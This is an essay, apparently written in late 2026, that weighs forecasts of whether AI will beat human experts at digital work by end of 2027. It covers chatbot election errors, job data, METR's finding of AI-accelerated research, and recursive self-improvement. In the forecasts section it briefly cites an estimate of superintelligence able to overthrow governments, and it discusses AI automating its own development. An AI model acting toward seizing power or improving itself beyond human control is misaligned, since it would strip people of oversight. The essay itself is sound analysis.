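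Models from the Claude family, which helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, gave people bad information about how to vote. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been off because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website.

Other tests found very different error rates:

- Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported in May that nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. The company Forum AI had asked about a wide range of news topics, so the election questions were probably less routine than where and when to vote.
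- States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's in autumn 2025, and in none a few months later.

The zero is only limited evidence that the answers were good. Partway through the second round, Google began to answer many election questions with only a list of links, which contains no statement that could be wrong. ChatGPT wrote full answers, but when the testers asked who was running for governor, it left out candidates 88.9% of the time. It mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4% of its answers.

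An election clerk would surely do better on such questions, although none of these studies tested one. But the failures come more from the products than from the limits of AI. The correct answers are mostly on official websites, and an agent told to look there and compare dates would probably get nearly all of them right. Companies tend to give the public answers that are quick and cheap to produce, not the best that AI can do. The errors matter to Musk's prediction mainly as a warning about reliability, because a system that can look something up but doesn't will make the same kind of mistake in accounting or law.

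### What has happened to jobs

AI's effects on employment have so far been small and mostly limited to the young, though one might expect employers to need far fewer people if AI could already do most office work better than people. In *No Widespread Displacement…* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. A job is "exposed" if AI could help with many of its tasks. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in the total number of employees.

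Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to a November report by Head Topics, and youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. The timing of the French decline also gives reason to doubt that AI caused it. The chatbots of late 2022 could do very little office work unaided, and interest rates were rising fast, which makes companies cautious about hiring.

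Call centres should be among the first workplaces to lose jobs to AI, because their work is digital, repetitive and easy to measure. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, reported in October 2026 that global call centre employment had grown for more than ten years to a peak in December 2023 and was now 5.3% below it. That is a fall of about 2% a year. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the Philippines, however, the industry's association says its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times.

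Job losses this slow don't refute a claim about what AI can do, because jobs would disappear well after AI became able to do them. A company that wants to replace its call centre first has to connect AI to its customer records, wait for contracts to run out and decide who is liable when AI promises a refund by mistake.

Falling employment wouldn't prove Musk right either. Employers may stop hiring beginners before AI can do the work, because they expect it to improve. They may also accept worse service because it costs less. If anything, a drop in openings for young workers while total employment holds steady looks like the effect of AI that can replace a beginner but still needs an expert to check its work.

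### Why heavy use is not proof of skill

Three independent research groups studied about 250,000 conversations with Claude and found that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of them, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026). About half of American adults use chatbots, and 60% read the AI summaries above their search results, according to Pew Research Center surveys cited by States United.

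Many of those readers never chose to use AI, because Google puts the summary at the top of the page. Others use AI because it is free and answers at once. A free translation is often good enough for a hotel booking, even if a professional translator would do better. Usage figures don't show that AI is better, because they don't compare the results.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities. They regard AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. The slow changes in employment fit their view.

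Musk's prediction concerns ability alone, so it is compatible with most of what Kapoor and colleagues say about institutions. A hospital's five-year delay in approving a program, for example, doesn't affect how good the program is. But Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. If that gap in ability is still there at the end of 2027, the prediction will be false on the strict reading and probably on the expert reading.

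The reply also leaves out how much of organisational change is digital work. Someone has to map how a company actually handles its invoices, move the data, rewrite the procedures, train the staff and persuade the finance director, and nearly all of this can be done on a screen. AI that was superhuman at all digital tasks would do this work better than any human consultant. Laws, contracts and distrust would still slow the change. But where companies are slow because AI is difficult to fit into their work, the delay is evidence that there is digital work AI can't yet do well.

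Few organisations can be keener to use AI than Anthropic, or know it better. It produces 45 times as much code as before, but its research is less than twice as fast, and reluctance to use AI can't explain much of that gap. Some of it must come from waiting for experiments to run on a limited number of chips, a delay that no amount of skill would remove entirely. The rest probably comes from work for which the company still relies on its people, such as choosing what to try and understanding the results.

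## What other forecasters expect by the end of 2027

Forecasters disagree by decades about when AI could take over the work that companies such as Anthropic still leave to people. The forecast closest to Musk's is the AI Futures Project's November 2026 update, in which Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This forecast has the same deadline as Musk's prediction and nearly matches the expert reading of it. At the other extreme, experts surveyed in spring 2026 expected a comparable milestone around 2050.

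### The forecasts side by side

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Earlier in the year he would have said this was most of a decade away. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, saw a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down.

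In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argued about an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI so quickly that years of progress happen in months.

Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon'*. His co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at a provisional 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, Nextgov/FCW reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026). The spring survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), in which "superforecasters" are people with the best records at predicting geopolitical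 events.

| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Chance or date | Closest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | April and May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Medians of 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens this century | Between professional and expert |
| Hassabis | Second half of 2026 | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | In two to three years | None, because human level is enough |
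| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Expert |
| Patel | 13 November 2026 | AI is at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly 2027 | Strict, except that ties count |
| Christiano | 16 November 2026 | Superintelligence could overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year | Probably expert |
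| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 | Unclear |
| Legg | 25 November 2026 | AI handles the cognitive tasks most people typically perform | 65% before 2028 | Below professional |
| Kokotajlo | 27 November 2026 | An intelligence explosion yields AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | Expert or strict |
| Erdil | 27 November 2026 | The same | About 20% before 2029 | Expert or strict |

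Christiano and Erdil used different deadlines from Musk's, but their forecasts can be roughly converted by assuming that the chance is the same in every month. Christiano's 1 in 3 within a year then becomes about 37% by the end of 2027. Erdil's 20% covers 25 months, of which 13 fall before Musk's deadline, so it becomes 1 − 0.8^(13/25), or about 11%. In the conversation itself, Erdil said 10–20% over three years, and 10% converts to less than 4%. These conversions probably overstate the chance by Musk's deadline, since an explosion is more likely late in the period, when AI is better.

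On something close to the expert reading, then, well-informed people give anything from about 4% to 65%.

### Why similar milestones get different dates

Legg's 65% is for minimal AGI, and his forecast as a whole counts more against Musk's prediction than for it. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, which covers an earlier interview, Legg defines minimal AGI as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Most people can't draft a merger contract or edit a feature film, so minimal AGI could arrive by the end of 2027 without making any of the three readings of Musk's prediction true. Legg expected full AGI, which covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies, three to six years after minimal AGI. If that gap still holds, minimal AGI at the end of 2027 would mean full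 AGI between 2030 and 2033.

Hassabis uses "AGI" without a qualifier to mean something much closer to Legg's full version. He has proposed testing whether an AI that knows only what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. His range for AGI starts in the second half of 2028, after Musk's deadline.

The AI Futures Project separates three milestones that headlines tend to merge:

- An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
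- A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI that such a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers in the world working without AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI is the group's milestone in the table of forecasts above.

Only the last comes close to Musk's "anything digital". An Automated Coder would settle the matter for programming and leave accounting and fiction open.

The survey's milestone requires less skill, since the 90th percentile is well below a top expert, but AI has to reach it in every mainly non-physical occupation. A single profession where AI lags could delay the milestone by years. That explains part of the gap between 2050 and the dates people gave in November. The survey's timing explains another part, because the panel answered before the summer's hacking incidents and the autumn's proofs. Neither seems enough to account for two decades. The panel evidently doubted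 that progress in programming and mathematics would spread quickly to everything else.

### How the forecasts are made

A survey median is the middle answer when everyone's dates are put in order. It reflects judgment rather than a calculation. No single enthusiast or sceptic can move it far, but the group as a whole can still be wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that nearly every group of forecasters had expected slower progress than AI made over the previous 18 months.

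The AI Futures Project combines judgment with models. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred a method based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. They subtract one from the uplift to get the gain, estimate how long the gain takes to double, and extend that growth until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder. In a made-up example, engineers now work three times as fast, so the gain is 2. If the gain doubles every four months, it reaches 16 after a year, and engineers work 17 times as fast. If it doubles every six months, it reaches 8, and they work nine times as fast. A small error in the doubling time can therefore change the forecast date a lot.

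For their November update, Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has taken over | Late 2027 |
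| Extend the growth in speed-up that each new point of general capability brings | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model and keep only the runs that match the speed-up seen in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The dates agree fairly well, but the methods use overlapping data, much of it from one company and a few recent months. An error in that data would shift all the dates together. The full model gave later dates when Lifland and colleagues also required its runs to match a smaller speed-up in May.

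The dates in the table are all for the AI researcher, although the full model can also forecast later milestones. For the expert reading to come true, AI must then beat experts in nearly every other field by the end of 2027. If the AI researcher has a 70% chance of arriving in 2027, and AI then has a 60% chance of beating the other experts in time, the total chance is 42%. For the total to be 65%, the second chance would have to be about 93%.

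Metaculus's question on the wager between Marcus and Brundage has the same deadline, but the forecast from January 2025 is too old to be very useful.

### What changed minds in autumn 2026

Most of the November forecasts respond to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data and staffing figures and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed around 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

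Lifland and colleagues estimate from this that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive forecast. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz himself was not surprised, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times.

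The finding is less certain than the reaction to it suggests. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. A figure of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. The evidence also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, where AI was already strongest.

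Anthropic wrote in its filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of progress caused by AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Patel's other main reason is AI's progress in mathematics, from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. He thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI is good at, because both reward persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields.

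Patel, Lifland's group and others all relied on METR's partly redacted report, so their forecasts do not independently confirm one another.

### How AI research could speed up everything else

The main argument for an early date runs in five steps:

1. AI already does a large part of the labour in AI research.
2. More and faster labour finds better training methods sooner.
3. Better methods produce better models, which speed up the research again.
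4. At some point the models no longer need human researchers.
5. Many copies of such a researcher then remove AI's remaining weaknesses, such as slow learning from few examples, until AI beats experts in other fields too.

The evidence for the first step is good. Patel cites Claude's growing share of the work at Anthropic and OpenAI's figures for the top 10% of AI users among its researchers, whose daily spending on internal coding agents rose from about $1,000 at the start of summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Spending doesn't measure output, but few managers would approve a sevenfold increase if they saw no benefit.

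Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what METR's doubling implies for the second step. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model improves because developers use more computing power and because they find better methods. Suppose each contributed half of the old pace. If computing power keeps growing as before, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double:

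0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

Cotra allows for uncertainty and uses a factor of two to three. Finding better methods in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In the simple model she uses, the two matter equally:

speed of discovery = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same chips, doubling the pace at which researchers discover methods takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. The easy ideas also run out sooner at the higher pace, so she guesses that AI must now be making researchers about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12. The two figures are encouragingly close, but people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up, and a different assumption about experiments would change her estimate a lot.

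A test described earlier is evidence against the fourth step. In October, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. Full automation requires AI to come up with the decisive ideas as well as do most of the labour.

### Erdil's doubts and the replies

Erdil accepts that AI is speeding up research, but he doubts the third step. He thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident that better software alone can keep the loop going while chips and real-world data stay roughly fixed. For an explosion, AI would have to become ten times more efficient at using the same resources, many times over, before the improvements ran out.

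Whether AI progress keeps accelerating depends on how much harder each doubling of AI's efficiency is than the last. Suppose one doubling lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling takes more work because the easy ideas are gone. If it takes 1.5 times as much work, the larger workforce finishes it in three quarters of the time, and progress keeps accelerating. But if it takes three times as much, the larger workforce needs 1.5 times as long, and progress slows down.

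| First doubling takes | Each doubling 1.5 times as much work | Each doubling three times as much work |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | About 2.4 doublings in a year | About 1.7 doublings in a year |
| Two months | No limit, reached within eight months | About 3.4 doublings in a year |

The two cases differ greatly by Musk's deadline if the loop starts fast, but hardly at all if it starts slowly. Whether Erdil is right therefore matters for the prediction mainly if the loop is already fast, and METR's range is too wide to show whether it is. The calculation also leaves out experiments, which need the same chips as the AI researchers and so make the slower case more likely.

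Kokotajlo replied that AI companies seem close to automating the whole research process, and that this is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. He thinks weaknesses such as AI's need for enormous amounts of data will then disappear fairly quickly. That is possible, but a forecast about what AI researchers will discover isn't evidence that they will discover it.

Patel answered other critics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). One of them, Cindy Wu, objected that an AI can only improve a score that somebody has defined, and that most of the work is turning vague goals into scores that can't be gamed. Patel replied that good general scores exist, such as how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. He added that methods invented for one purpose tend to find other uses. Researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's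 language models, to beat the best translation systems, and it turned out to work for images too.

He also cited a study with a Princeton student that compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Data accounted for more of the progress than model design, but the gains from data came mainly from filtering it and generating artificial examples, which AI researchers can do without knowing any other field.

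This is a better answer to Wu on general intelligence than on particular professions. A model that learns games quickly may still fail to recognize when a client's silence means no. Patel himself says that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. His argument depends on that changing within about a year of automated research. Most of that year would fall after Musk's deadline unless the automation came early in 2027.

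Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest shop for computer games, and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed, but his median date for full automation is 2040.

### How fast capability is rising

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, adjusting for their difficulty so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, five points above GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*. Epoch had estimated the earlier trend at about 14 points a year.

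At that rate the record would be about 190 by the end of 2027, and at twice the rate about 206. No score on the index marks "superhuman" AI. The index can also miss real differences between models, as with GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly ties with Fable 5.2 but scored 17 points lower on tasks from Epoch's own work. The ECI is much more useful for detecting an acceleration than for estimating when AI will reach Musk's milestone.

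METR used Anthropic's internal version of the index, which includes unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone would support a less dramatic interpretation, with one jump when Mythos appeared and otherwise no change in pace.

### Chips, electricity and money

Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Even at this slower rate, developers will have far more chips in late 2027 than they do now.

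The shortage Musk describes, at least 15 gigawatts, would be serious. Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in operation, has about 0.95 gigawatts for its computers, so the gap equals nearly 16 such sites. Patel's *Dylan Patel* (2026) argues that Anthropic and OpenAI earn more from each chip than their competitors and can outbid them. These two laboratories, the most likely to make Musk's prediction come true, would therefore probably be the last to run short.

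Cotra's split gives a rough idea of the delay. Computing power contributes 0.5 of the doubled pace of 2. If a shortage halved that contribution, the pace would fall to 1.75, and progress that would have taken 13 months would take almost 15. Running fewer experiments would add to the delay, so a severe shortage might set the leaders back a few months.

Falling share prices take longer to have an effect. 24/7 Wall St. reported in December that the PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value in October and November. This makes it harder to raise money for new data centres, but a data centre whose financing starts now is unlikely to be used for training models before late 2027. Revenue matters more in the short run. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025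 and at an eightfold annual rate in the part of 2026 he covered. With revenue growing that fast, the companies can buy many chips even when investors are nervous.

A financial crisis early in 2027 could push the deadline back by a year or more. Dwarkesh and Dylan Patel discuss whether more than $10 trillion of AI spending by the end of the decade could raise interest rates enough to bankrupt some countries. For now, though, the sell-off looks like a problem for 2028 and later.

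### Deliberate delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) modelled the training delay and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, and its competitors don't have to wait.

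Amodei's proposed law would do more, because it would make every frontier laboratory wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next. If two such models appeared in 2027, the waits would total four to six months, enough to make Musk's prediction fail if it would otherwise have narrowly come true. Musk backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, but David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has called the proposed law "regulatory capture", and Congress would have to pass it very early in 2027 for it to affect the outcome.

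*DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called for a pause in frontier training. The entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that enforcing a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". His objection is stronger against a ban on research than against a ban on giant training runs, since a data centre the size of Colossus 2 is hard to hide. Christiano wants the laboratories to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. That would directly target the feedback loop behind the early forecasts, but inspectors would find it much harder to check than a pause in giant training runs.

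A general pause in the first half of 2027 would almost certainly keep the prediction from coming true. Nothing in the politics of December 2026 makes a pause likely, though an accident could change that within weeks.

### The forecasters' interests and records

Todd compared forecasts with events and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and he suggests that what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. The comparison is a good reason to discount the survey's date of 2050, at least somewhat. It also suggests multiplying company leaders' timelines by up to three, which would turn Hassabis's two to three years into as many as nine.

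*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) gives a less favorable count. By September, only one of its five settled forecasts had come true, a gold medal for AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses include the claim that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Five forecasts is a small sample, and the ledger deliberately collects the most attention-getting predictions. It also grades a forecast that comes true slightly late the same as one that is badly wrong. Claude's share of the code written at Anthropic passed 90% in September 2026, so the coding forecast was off by less than a year, at least at that company.

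The AI Futures Project has moved its dates both later and earlier. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set *AI 2027* in the year they considered most likely, although their medians were later. By the beginning of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had moved to late 2029, and the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought it back to mid-2028. The group publishes its reasoning and admits when its model was wrong, which is more than most forecasters do. But it revised its forecast sharply within days of METR's report, in a post where it warned of possible modelling errors, and some of that move may not last.

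Its members also campaign for a pause, and a nearer date makes a pause more urgent. Hassabis and Legg work for a company that sells AI. Christiano is on the board of another, OpenAI, though he argues for restrictions that might hurt its business. Erdil works for the same company as Hassabis and Legg and has no obvious reason to play AI down, so his low estimate is harder to dismiss than a sceptic's would be. This is especially true because he barely changed his long-run view in a month when nearly everyone around him was moving closer to Musk's prediction.
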